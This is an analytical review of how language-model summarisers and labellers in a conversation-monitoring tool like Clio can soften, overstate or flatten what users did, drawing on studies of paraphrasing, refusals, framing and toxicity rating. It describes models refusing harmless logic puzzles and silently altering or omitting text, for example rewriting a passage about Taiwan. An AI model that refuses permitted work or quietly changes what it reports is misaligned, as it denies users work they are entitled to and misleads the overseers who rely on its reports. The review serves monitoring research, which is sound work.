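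Models can fail to preserve the balance between opposing sides even when they are given all the texts. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had five models summarise 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between two sides, and the rest were split 75 to 25 one way or the other. One of their measures compares each side's share of the summary with its share of the sources. By this measure, with an ordinary prompt, 55 to 58% of the review summaries were unfair, depending on the model. For tweets, the figure was almost exactly two-thirds for every model.

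The proportion of lopsided sets was also two-thirds. The models may have given both sides similar space whatever the input, which would be unfair only to the lopsided sets, where the majority view would get too little space. The published averages do not show which side was under-represented, so the experiment is evidence that summaries distort proportions but not that they always favour the common view.

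Huang and colleagues then told the models to count the opinions on each side before summarising, which brought modest and uneven gains. For GPT-4o mini, adding the count to a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of unfair review summaries from 55% to 51%. In one example, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not count the opinions as instructed. The summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true numbers in the prompt. This suggests that a labeller would do better with a count of what the cluster contains, which Clio's naming prompt does not provide. However, chatbot conversations rarely divide into two known sides, and a ten-word name has little room for proportions.

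### Groups too small to publish

An analyst could ask for more clusters, and the eulogies might then get their own. But in research runs, that cluster might be too small to publish, in which case Clio would drop it or merge it with another.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The higher minimum should make users harder to identify, but it will also hide more of the unusual ways in which people use Claude. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the original design's privacy measures may also hide discussions of some public figures and organisations.

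Staff also remove material. Anthropic reviewed every cluster from the open-ended questions before sharing results with the three outside research groups. For Stanford, it redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters, which held 4.28% of the conversations. For METR, the figures were 1.8% and 2.96%. The affected clusters were larger than average in both cases, and more than twice the average size in Stanford's. Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of clusters describing misuse and redacted only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the shared data underrepresents those methods.

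### What a label is for

Much of this omission is deliberate and reasonable, because a name that listed every exception would be unreadable. The name "Write wedding speeches and toasts" is still true of 490 of the 500 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

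This defence works well for reports on the most common uses of a chatbot. It is less convincing for Clio's other purpose, finding "unknown unknowns", or risks that nobody had anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio this way after Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections.

For the elections, Anthropic first had a model pick out conversations with any connection to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Suppose a type of misuse makes up 0.1% of all conversations, and the filter keeps 1% of conversations, including every case of the misuse. The misuse then makes up 10% of what is left, so it is much more likely to form its own cluster. Authorised staff could also rerun Clio on anything suspicious, without the minimum cluster sizes, and read some of the conversations. But filtering by topic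 helps only if somebody has already guessed which topic to check. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned.

The coordinated abuse that Clio uncovered without such a filter was large in scale. Besides the search-keyword accounts, it included many accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play and several that resold access to Claude. Anthropic may not have expected these activities, but there were enough of them to form a noticeable pattern.

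Clio's concern scores could reveal a few alarming conversations that a cluster's name omits, but averaging the scores hides them. If ten conversations in a cluster of 500 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.08. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with averages below 1.75 out of a chart comparing concern scores with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers, to make the chart easier to read. This cluster would need 94 conversations scoring 5 to appear in it. Counting the conversations that score 4 or 5 would reveal all ten, provided the model had scored them correctly.

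## Do safety-trained models soften what they describe?

Companies train their chatbots not to write offensive or dangerous text, and similar models then summarise and label what users wrote. Safety training might make descriptions of death threats milder without changing descriptions of wedding speeches, whereas limits on space affect both equally. If the training does have this effect, analysts will underestimate harmful uses in particular.

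Suppose a user asks a chatbot to improve a CV and then to write threatening messages to a former partner. The threats can disappear from the summary in four ways:

| Route | What the summariser might write | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with this conversation" | A gap in the data |
| Euphemism | "Write firm messages to a former partner" | A milder request than the real one |
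| Generic name | "Draft personal messages" | A true description that would also fit birthday greetings |
| Omission | "Improve a CV" | A true description of the harmless part |

Software can count refusals, but other kinds of softening produce ordinary sentences that give no sign of a problem. There are hints that labellers also soften descriptions of whole clusters. Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio was less accurate on concerning topics than on ordinary ones, and suspected that evasiveness was part of the reason.

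### Why training on answers could affect reports

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare alternative answers, then training the model to favour answers like the ones they preferred. An answer that contains a slur will usually lose the comparison. But in a report of abuse, the slur may be the most important fact. To report it properly, the model must have learnt that describing an insult is different from making one. If most of its training examples were ordinary chats, it may avoid offensive words even when it is describing abuse.

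Another, simpler explanation is that much of the text models learn from is edited prose, which is more polite than an angry message, so a model might tone the message down even without safety training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after its safety training.

### Paraphrasing slurs

*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of softening. The researchers took 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms, and collected 23,347 sentences from the web that contained them. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each sentence three times, using a prompt that did not mention tone.

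The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or 0.3%. It changed the wording much more often. One sentence was a question about the risk of HIV from oral sex that included a homophobic slur aimed at the reader. Two of the paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", and the other began "Hey there". All three kept the medical question but left no sign that the original was insulting.

Ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. They produced ratings for 2,269 sentences on a four-step scale: 1 for formal or polite, 2 for informal, 3 for derogatory and 4 for taboo. Ferrara and colleagues defined the average shift for originals at level *c* as

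Δ_*c* = (1/*N*_*c*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*ĉ*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢ),

where *c*ᵢ is the level of original *i*, *ĉ*ᵢⱼ is the level of its paraphrase *j*, and *N*_*c* is the number of paraphrases of originals at level *c*. A negative shift means that the paraphrases were milder.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
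| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Just over half of the taboo sentences became merely informal, and 59% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite.

Inconsistent ratings could produce some of this pattern even if the paraphrases were no milder. A taboo sentence is already at the top of the scale, so any disagreement about its paraphrase will lower the average. But if inconsistency were the whole explanation, about as many sentences would move up between any two levels as down. Ferrara and colleagues checked this with Bowker's test, which adds up the imbalances:

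χ² = Σ_{*i*<*j*} (*n*ᵢⱼ − *n*ⱼᵢ)² / (*n*ᵢⱼ + *n*ⱼᵢ),

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of originals at level *i* with a paraphrase at level *j*. Four levels make six pairs, so chance alone would give a value of around 6. The result was 138, which is strong evidence that the paraphrases really were milder.

The cause of the change is less clear. Ferrara and colleagues attribute it to safety training, but they tested paraphrases from only one model, which had already been safety-trained. The informal sentences also give some support to the simpler explanation, because they were not offensive, yet nearly half changed level and on average they became more formal.

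Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models rate the sentences. Phi 3.5 Mini, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 often rated the paraphrase at the same level as the original, and their ratings shifted by an average of only −0.6 to −0.9 for sentences they rated as taboo. Llama 3.1 erred in the other direction, with an average shift of −2.33. The best of the six agreed with the experts' rating for 52% of the sentences. A small model would therefore be unreliable for judging whether another model's summaries are too mild.

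These figures do not measure how much Clio softens its summaries. A paraphrase should preserve tone, but a summary of what the user wanted often need not. "Ask about the risk of HIV" would be a good answer to Clio's question about the task. The missing slur would matter in a study of how users talk about other people. Clio's prompts also include an instruction to describe harm specifically, which the paraphrasing prompt lacked.

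### Flattened reviews

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries directly, though of ordinary texts. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then classified the tone of every text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. For reviews, the summary's tone differed from the original's in 14.5 to 16% of cases with three models, and in 34.5% with Phi-3-mini.

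The most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6.2 to 7.4% of reviews with the first three models and 21.2% with Phi-3-mini. Negative reviews also became neutral, in 2.8 to 6.9% of cases. The published figures for GPT-3.5 imply that its summaries included 3.6 percentage points fewer positive texts than the reviews did, 4.6 points fewer negative ones, and 8.2 points more neutral ones. The model flattened both praise and complaints, whereas simply favouring good news would have increased the positive share.

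Llama 3 8B changed the tone of 21.9% of the news interviews, but the changes largely cancelled out. The tone went from negative to neutral in 8.9% of the interviews and from neutral to negative in 8.0%, so the share of negative texts fell by only about one percentage point.

Some of the changes may be mistakes by the classifier, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the customer's star rating 92% of the time in a check on 500 reviews. If it made independent mistakes on 8% of the reviews and 8% of the summaries, up to 15% of the pairs would appear to change tone even if every summary were faithful. That is about as many as Alessa and colleagues found for three of the models. The mistakes are probably not independent, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to have a summary that is hard to classify too. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their total number, because random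 mistakes would not explain why so many more reviews became neutral than stopped being neutral.

If models flatten summaries of chatbot conversations in the same way, delighted and furious users may both end up in a cluster called "Give feedback on the assistant's answer". An analyst comparing the moods of two groups of users would then find them more alike than they were.

### Harmful text in harmless tasks

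The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier. More recent models have had different safety training, so they may behave differently.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including two newer ones, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave each model 1,357 harmful texts and nine harmless tasks to perform on them, such as translating, polishing or summarising. OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged all the texts as harmful, and the researchers ran it again on the models' outputs.

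On average, 40% of the summaries were flagged. Chu and colleagues count each flagged summary as a safety failure because they think the model should have stopped when it detected the harmful material. But someone studying how people use chatbots would usually want the summariser to continue and report that material.

The other 60% of the summaries were not all refused or softened, since an accurate summary of a harmful text need not be harmful itself. "The text describes ways to bully a classmate" might well pass the classifier. Polishing is a better test, because a polished text should keep all the content of the original. The classifier should therefore flag nearly all the polished texts, but it flagged only 32%. Refusals and softening probably account for much of the shortfall, although the study does not separate them.

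The effect varied widely with the type of harm. On average across all the models, a text with graphic violence led to flagged results in 4.8 of the nine tasks, and a hateful text in 0.9. If summaries in a usage study followed the same pattern, hateful conversations would lose much more of their offensive content than violent ones. An analyst could then conclude that violent content was more common than hateful content when the two were equally common.

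Newer models sometimes let more through than older ones. Across all nine tasks, the classifier flagged 36% of GPT-5.2's results, compared with 22% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) told models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, such as abortion, policing and religion. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The stated reason was the length of the text in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two rates would be nearly equal. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages.

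The rates count only explicit refusals. Sometimes the models appeared to cooperate but changed the text. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it replied instead that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered to leave out the graphic parts or gave a summary in "neutral" language. For a page on ethnic stereotypes, GPT-5 declined to repeat the text but offered to "paraphrase the content while omitting demeaning language".

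That offer combines two of the ways harm can disappear from a summary, though here GPT-5 told the user what it would leave out. A summariser with two sentences to describe a conversation may leave out the harm without saying so. Dai and colleagues describe OpenAI's wider move from refusals towards partial answers that the company considers safe. Such answers may be more helpful to users, but they could make a summariser's bias harder to detect, because an analyst can count refusals but not unmarked omissions.

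### Refusals as missing data

Even an explicit refusal can bias the results if the analyst simply drops the conversation. Suppose 5% of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the summariser refuses 30% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. This leaves 350 harmful conversations and 9,405 others, so the harmful share appears to be 3.6%. In general, the reported share is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*_h) / [*p*(1 − *r*_h) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*_o)],

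where *p* is the true share of harmful conversations, and *r*_h and *r*_o are the refusal rates for harmful and other conversations. The two shares are equal only if the refusal rates are equal.

In this example, the summariser refused only 245 conversations, or 2.45%, but that made the reported share of harmful conversations more than a quarter too low. If the analyst reports the refusals, readers can at least work out that the true share is between 3.5%, if none of the 245 was harmful, and 5.95%, if all of them were.

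A change in the refusal rate can also look like a change in what users do. If a new version of the summariser refused 60% of the harmful conversations instead of 30%, their reported share would fall from 3.6% to 2.1%, even if users behaved the same way. Dai and colleagues found that refusal rates can change quickly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. OpenAI had not announced the change, which involved only a handful of pages because each topic began with ten.

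Sometimes a separate filter blocks a text before the model can respond. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, gave 25 models 600 harmless logic puzzles, most of them hidden in old letters, receipts and logbooks. Content filters blocked 585 of the 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model did very well on the 14 puzzles it answered, so the low number of answers is weak evidence about its ability. Claude Opus 5 answered some of the puzzles written as prose but refused all 120 in formal notation. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600.

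Eisner therefore reports the blocked puzzles as missing instead of counting them as wrong. The same problem could affect summaries of harmless conversations. A filter might remove many conversations about formal logic, for example, and an analyst who assumed it removed only dangerous material would misjudge what was missing.

Models that score other models' behaviour also sometimes refuse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making safety tests more realistic. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as judges, scored transcripts of one model trying to draw another into misbehaviour. If a judge refused a transcript produced by one method, the researchers dropped that scenario for every method in the comparison. In one comparison of 50 scenarios, refusals by Opus 5 left 42 to 45 usable, depending on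 what it was scoring.

This keeps the comparison fair because every method is scored on the same scenarios. But if the judge mostly refuses the worst transcripts, the average for every method will look too mild. This solution is also hard to apply to real conversations. If an analyst compares students with programmers and the summariser refuses a student's conversation, the programmers' data has no matching conversation to remove.

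### When the company removes the harm

Softening by a model is different from company staff deciding to withhold something, as they did with the redactions in Anthropic's 2026 pilot. Of the three studies, Oxford's had the largest share of open-ended clusters redacted or removed by Anthropic, at 3.33%. Those clusters held 3.85% of the conversations.

The redactions of misuse kept most of the information that a study of misuse needs, because they hid people's methods but not their aims. Anthropic also told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, so they could allow for the gaps. But when a model tones down summaries, the only way to identify which ones is to compare them with the conversations.

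Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of its redactions. Anthropic's own Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share, and AI researchers told Guo that companies generally release only the data they want the public to see. The two kinds of softening can also overlap, because a company can build its policy into the model itself. DeepSeek's statement about Taiwan matched the Chinese government's position, and Chinese law requires AI companies to ensure generated content reflects "core socialist values".

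Softened descriptions can also undermine Anthropic's own review. Its staff check the cluster names and descriptions before release, and the company passes clusters that reveal misuse to its Safeguards team. If the model labels a cluster of threats "Draft personal messages", the reviewers will have no reason to redact or report it.

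## Can labels make conversations sound worse than they were?

Labels can also make conversations sound worse than they were. In its August 2026 guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that its cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety issues. A description may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence".

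Anthropic gives two reasons why labels can make conversations sound worse than they were. Its prompts encourage the labeller to describe harm clearly, and Claude tends to name a fault, even a minor one, when asked to characterise a conversation. The published prompts are firmer evidence than Anthropic's guidance, which gives no count of overstated labels and so relies on the company's judgement. Anthropic knows the tool best, but it also has an interest in readers discounting alarming labels, because many of them describe its own product.

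### What the prompts ask for

The prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2024 tell both the summariser and the labeller to "assume neither good nor bad faith" and not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics. The instructions at these two steps don't favour harm, but the labeller's examples lean towards it. Of the three example cluster names, one is about sexual role-play, one about spam for gambling websites and one about maths homework.

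The preference enters when the labeller proposes broader categories for the clusters. The prompts for this step and for merging near-duplicates both add that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". For example, a group of similar clusters might cover excuses for missing parties, notes to teachers and forged medical certificates. "Write excuses and personal notes" and "Forge documents and deceive others" would both be reasonable categories, but the instruction favours the second. Every cluster must then go into the category that fits best, so if the innocent category was dropped during merging, the party excuses may end up under forgery.

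The labeller can correct this when it renames the categories, because the prompt for that step does not include the preference. But it works from the cluster names, so it can't fix a name that was already too harsh.

The preference may help explain why Clio filed some invented questions about academic cheating under falsified research. Tamkin and colleagues do not report running Clio on the same data without the sentence. The comparison would be cheap, since they estimate that building the hierarchy for 100,000 conversations costs six cents.

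### Questions that assume a problem

A facet can cause overstatement before the labeller is involved. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a facet for the user's attitude to running, based on anything in the conversation that might reveal it. If the user has only asked for book recommendations, the summariser still has to answer, and may report that the user dislikes running on the grounds that an interest in books suggests a preference for stationary activities. Similarly, if a facet requires a critique of a conversation in which Claude behaved well, Claude will find something to criticise and state it plainly.

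Experiments on factual questions suggest the same. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested how models respond to questions that take a false claim for granted. When the presupposition was strong, even models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 37 to 70% of the false claims. The question "What went wrong in this conversation?" likewise presupposes that something went wrong, but the experiments did not cover questions of that kind.

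Anthropic's pilot produced one suspected case, the Oxford facet that the company withdrew because of its wording. The appendix does not give the question, but it refers readers to the guidance on interpreting clusters, which explains how this can happen. Oxford had tried its questions on WildChat first, so either the fault went unnoticed there or a later revision introduced it. Anthropic's reviewers read only cluster names and descriptions, so they could judge that the labels looked wrong but could not check them against the conversations.

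Anthropic recommends giving such facets an explicit "nothing notable" or "n/a" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, did both when looking for friction between users and Claude. A model first answered yes or no to whether each conversation contained "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". If the answer was yes, the summariser described what went wrong, but it could still answer "No friction detected". However, the researchers also supplied the opening words "The friction occurs when", which makes that answer ungrammatical and probably discourages it.

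The yes-or-no question was broad enough to include misunderstandings, unmet expectations and rounds of clarification, and the answer was yes for 49.7% of conversations. That figure is plausible, because Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, and they stress that it is often productive. But a reader who knows only that about half of all conversations contained friction may imagine many users arguing with Claude.

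In another of their facets, 81.5% of conversations were labelled "blunt" and 11.6% "neutral". "Blunt" was defined as making bare requests without softening language or acknowledging Claude's answers, and "neutral" as being matter-of-fact and leaving out the usual politeness markers. A request such as "Convert this to a table" could fit either definition. Calling the larger category "plain" would have made the same users sound much less brusque.

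When other people report a study's results, they also need to say if a percentage excludes conversations labelled "not applicable". Shao and colleagues found no actionable task in 34% of conversations. Of the rest, 56% involved tasks with serious consequences, such as work that affects outsiders or is hard to undo. That is about 37% of all conversations (0.56 × 0.66), but Anthropic reported the finding as "over half of Claude conversations" in its announcement of the pilot.

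Prompt wording also made a large difference during development. The Stanford team tested each facet on ten WildChat conversations, and labels from the first-draft prompts matched human labels only 56% of the time. The team then revised the prompts until every label matched. Even on new conversations, ten matches out of ten would be consistent with a true match rate as low as 72%, by the Wilson formula. The team used the same ten conversations to revise the prompts and to test them, so the real accuracy could well be lower.

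### A rare problem in 10,000 conversations

Suppose an analyst applies the facet "How is the user trying to deceive someone?" to 10,000 conversations, of which 200 (2%) contain a real attempt at deception. If the summariser has no way to answer "not at all", it will describe a deception in all 10,000. It will describe someone who wanted a polite way to turn down an invitation as a user who "seeks to conceal their reasons from the host".

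A classifier that runs first will help a great deal, but less than its accuracy suggests. If it catches 95% of the real cases, it keeps 190 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 conversations, it keeps 490 of those. That leaves 680 conversations, of which only 28% are real cases. In general, the real share of the flagged conversations is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the true share of real cases, *s* is the proportion of real cases that the classifier catches, and *f* is the proportion of other conversations that it wrongly flags. When the problem is rare, *f* matters far more than *s*. Catching every real case would raise the real share only from 28% to 29%, whereas reducing the false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%.

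Even after the classifier has run, the facet still needs to allow the answer "nothing notable". Otherwise the summariser will describe a deception in each of the 490 ordinary conversations. If it answered "nothing notable" for 80% of those, and mistakenly for 10% of the real cases, 269 descriptions would remain and 64% of them would be of real deceptions. The two precautions work better together, although Anthropic offers them as alternatives.

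False alarms are also likely to resemble one another. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and found clusters of them. Some were about CVs and job applications, which may have triggered the classifiers because they contain many personal details. Others were about security-related programming questions or combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Because k-means groups similar conversations, it will group similar mistakes too. An analyst could therefore find a large, coherent cluster of "deceptions" that consisted entirely of false alarms.

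Tamkin and colleagues recognised these false alarms by their low average concern scores. The lowest score on that scale means "not concerning at all", and models evidently don't rate everything as concerning when the question allows a harmless answer.

Anthropic followed its own advice about filtering in a study of personal guidance. It started with roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to select those in which people sought such guidance. Another classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the selected conversations, according to a passage from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes. If Anthropic had instead used a facet to ask in what way Claude was sycophantic, it would probably have got answers for many of the other 91% too.

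### When the worst cases name the cluster

Grouping can make the overstatement worse. Say that 100 of the 680 flagged conversations form one cluster. Three users wanted forged medical certificates, 25 wanted help with small lies, such as an excuse for missing work, and 72 were not deceiving anybody. The labeller reads 50 of the 100 summaries. The chance that it reads at least one about forgery is

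1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.88.

Names tend to emphasise the gravest conversations, so the labeller might call the cluster "Deceive employers with excuses and forged documents". The analyst then sees that name beside a count of 100, although only three conversations in the cluster involved forgery. If a broader category called "Commit fraud and deception" includes this cluster and several like it, the count may rise to several hundred.

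Anthropic therefore recommends using categorical classifiers to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. It strongly advises against treating the clusters as precise measurements of how often a behaviour occurs.

A severe label can also make other tools look less accurate than they are. One of Clio's clusters had the title "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged 60% of its conversations. Because the model's concern scores for the cluster were high, Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers missed many of the rest. But if the title described only the most extreme requests, some of the unflagged 40% may have been mild enough that the classifiers were right not to flag them. The concern scores can't rule this out, because they are also a model's judgements,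 averaged over the cluster.

### Measurements from news and online comments

The best measurements of overstatement come from text other than conversations. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence news summaries by people with 15,499 summaries by 27 systems. It counted a summary as framed if it steered the reader towards one interpretation, for example through loaded wording or selective emphasis. For one article, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat being sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary described "a growing scandal".

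Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts then checked 320 of the machine-written summaries. They found framing in 77.8% of those that the models had called framed, and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates:

framing rate = 0.778*q* + 0.163(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the share that the three models called framed. After this correction, people had framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Many of the larger systems, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rates on both subjects. Smaller systems often framed less than people did, but partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any clear interpretation.

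The comparison with people is less certain than the difference between systems, because the experts checked only machine-written summaries. The correction assumes that the three voting models made the same mistakes about human writing as about machine writing. The benchmark also doesn't measure severity, so a summary that played down a scandal would count as framed, just like one that exaggerated it.

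*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) gives clearer evidence about severity and tests much newer models. It uses 1.25 million news-site comments that crowd workers had already rated for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated the comments using the same question and definitions. It called 22% of them toxic, while 7.6% were called toxic by at least half of their human raters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a smaller sample toxic.

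The models were especially likely to mistake direct address for hostility. Among comments that people had judged not to be toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without words such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence when "you" was changed to "they".

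This bias changed the trend across reply levels as well as the total. Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed it falling slightly. An analyst studying chatbot use could make a similar mistake if the model tended to misread one group's writing style. The problem with "you" may not carry over to chatbots, however, because Yue did not find it in a set of dialogues between people and a chatbot.

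### Milder words and a lower bar

These results are compatible with the evidence of softening, such as GPT-4o mini's tendency to replace slurs with neutral words. A model can describe explicit content mildly and still readily label someone's conduct as a problem.

A user might insult a colleague in a draft email and ask Claude to correct the grammar. If the facet is about the task, the summary may be "Correct the grammar of a message to a colleague", which leaves out the insult. If the facet is about what was concerning, the summary may be "The user engages in workplace harassment", which turns one rude email into a pattern of behaviour. Neither summary includes the wording of the insult, so an analyst can't tell how bad it was.

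Small changes in the question can reverse the error even with the same model. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label tweets as offensive or not, and a separate set as hate speech or not:

| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
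| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Mistral and Qwen were more likely to miss an offensive tweet than to flag an inoffensive one, but in the hate-speech test they were more likely to flag a tweet that wasn't hateful than to miss one that was. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in that test were hateful, but only because its misses and false alarms cancelled out. Kotte also tried adding a reminder about safety, describing the model as a labelling function, and letting it reason before answering. None of these changes corrected the errors across all three models.

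Letting a model answer "No" or "nothing notable" can also produce the opposite bias, making conversations sound better than they were. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four commercial chatbots labelled Bengali social media comments and were told to answer "No" if they were unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. They missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones, compared with a human reference. Some of these errors may reflect difficulty with Bengali, but telling a model to choose "nothing notable" when in doubt is still riskier than letting it choose that label when nothing happened.

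In Clio, the likely direction of the error therefore depends on the facet and the step. Softening is probably the greater risk when a facet asks about the task, because nothing prompts the summariser to find fault, while overstatement is probably the greater risk when a facet asks about problems. The preference for harmful categories then makes overstatement more likely at the upper levels of the hierarchy, whatever the facet. Clio's manual review is consistent with errors in both directions, since some titles for flagged clusters were too generic about the harm, while summaries of long conversations tended to keep the most harmful requests. But nobody has published a test that measures how severity changes as the same conversations pass through every step.

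### When false alarms are worth the cost

Anthropic says its prompts favour recall over precision, which means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real cases. This is often sensible for safety work. In the example above, the classifier flagged 680 conversations and missed ten real cases. A stricter one might catch 60% of the real cases and wrongly flag 0.5% of the others. It would flag 169 conversations, 71% of them real, but miss 80 real cases. If those cases involved plans for violence, few people would choose the stricter classifier to save staff from reading 511 more conversations.

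A review is worthwhile if *qL* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the case is real, *L* is the harm the review would prevent if it is, and *c* is the cost of the review. With *q* at 28%, the harm has to be more than about 3.6 times the cost. Without the classifier, *q* would be 2% and the harm would have to be more than 50 times the cost.

This reasoning depends on somebody checking the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads, and reported in 2024 that Anthropic did not take automatic enforcement action based on clusters alone. In a safety investigation, a few authorised staff can open the conversations and discover that a cluster of "deceptions" is really about CVs, but the false alarm still means that a stranger has read someone's employment history.

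Research on ordinary use has different needs. An analyst who counted all 680 flagged conversations would report deception in 6.8% of conversations instead of 2%, and could not open the conversations to check. Yet the published prompts for building the hierarchy describe the task as improving "safety, monitoring, and observability", and Tamkin and colleagues provide no separate version for research.

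## Why do labels of different groups come to sound alike?

A label can describe its own cluster fairly but be of little use because it would fit many other clusters equally well. Tamkin and colleagues print six WildChat conversations. In one, the user asked for everyday concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". In another, the user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put both under the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which would fit most of what people ask a chatbot.

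The name is true, so the problem only becomes visible when somebody compares the labels with one another.

### Where the shared wording comes from

Some of the sameness comes from Clio's instructions. Every summary of the task continues from the words "The task is to". The instructions also ban proper nouns, so questions about two rival spreadsheet programs may both become questions about "spreadsheet software". Tamkin and colleagues ran the summariser at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at 0.2 the model nearly always picks the likeliest ones. If "provide guidance on" is a likely phrase, it will appear in many summaries.

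This uniformity is partly useful. People ask for the same thing in many ways, and a summariser that turns "fix my CV" and "make my résumé less embarrassing" into the same sentence helps group them together. But stock phrases can also make different requests look alike.

Cluster names for the user's request must be in the imperative, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". Names therefore tend to start with a verb, and the same few verbs recur. Clio gave each of the six WildChat conversations a cluster name at three levels, and 11 of those 18 names, counting repeats, begin with "assist", "create" or "explain". The word "diverse" appears in three of the five different top-level names, where it means only that the contents vary.

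The higher levels of the hierarchy add to the problem, even though the prompts for proposing and merging categories warn against vague names. When the labeller renames a category, the new name must reflect "all of the clusters" in it. If a few clusters fit badly, a name that covers them too has to be broad.

The labeller also renames each category without access to the others, so it can bring back an overlap that the merging step had removed. Labels can also repeat across levels. The Minecraft conversation is under "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design" at both the bottom and the top of the hierarchy.

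### Models repeat themselves

Language models produce less varied text than people do even when nobody prescribes the form. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 390 open-ended prompts to 23 open models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They embedded the answers and calculated the average similarity between pairs:

2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) Σ_{*i*<*j*} cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

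where *z*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*, *n* is the number of answers, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. There were only about three human answers per prompt, but the gap between one model and different people also appeared when Davey and colleagues compared short sequences of characters instead of embeddings.

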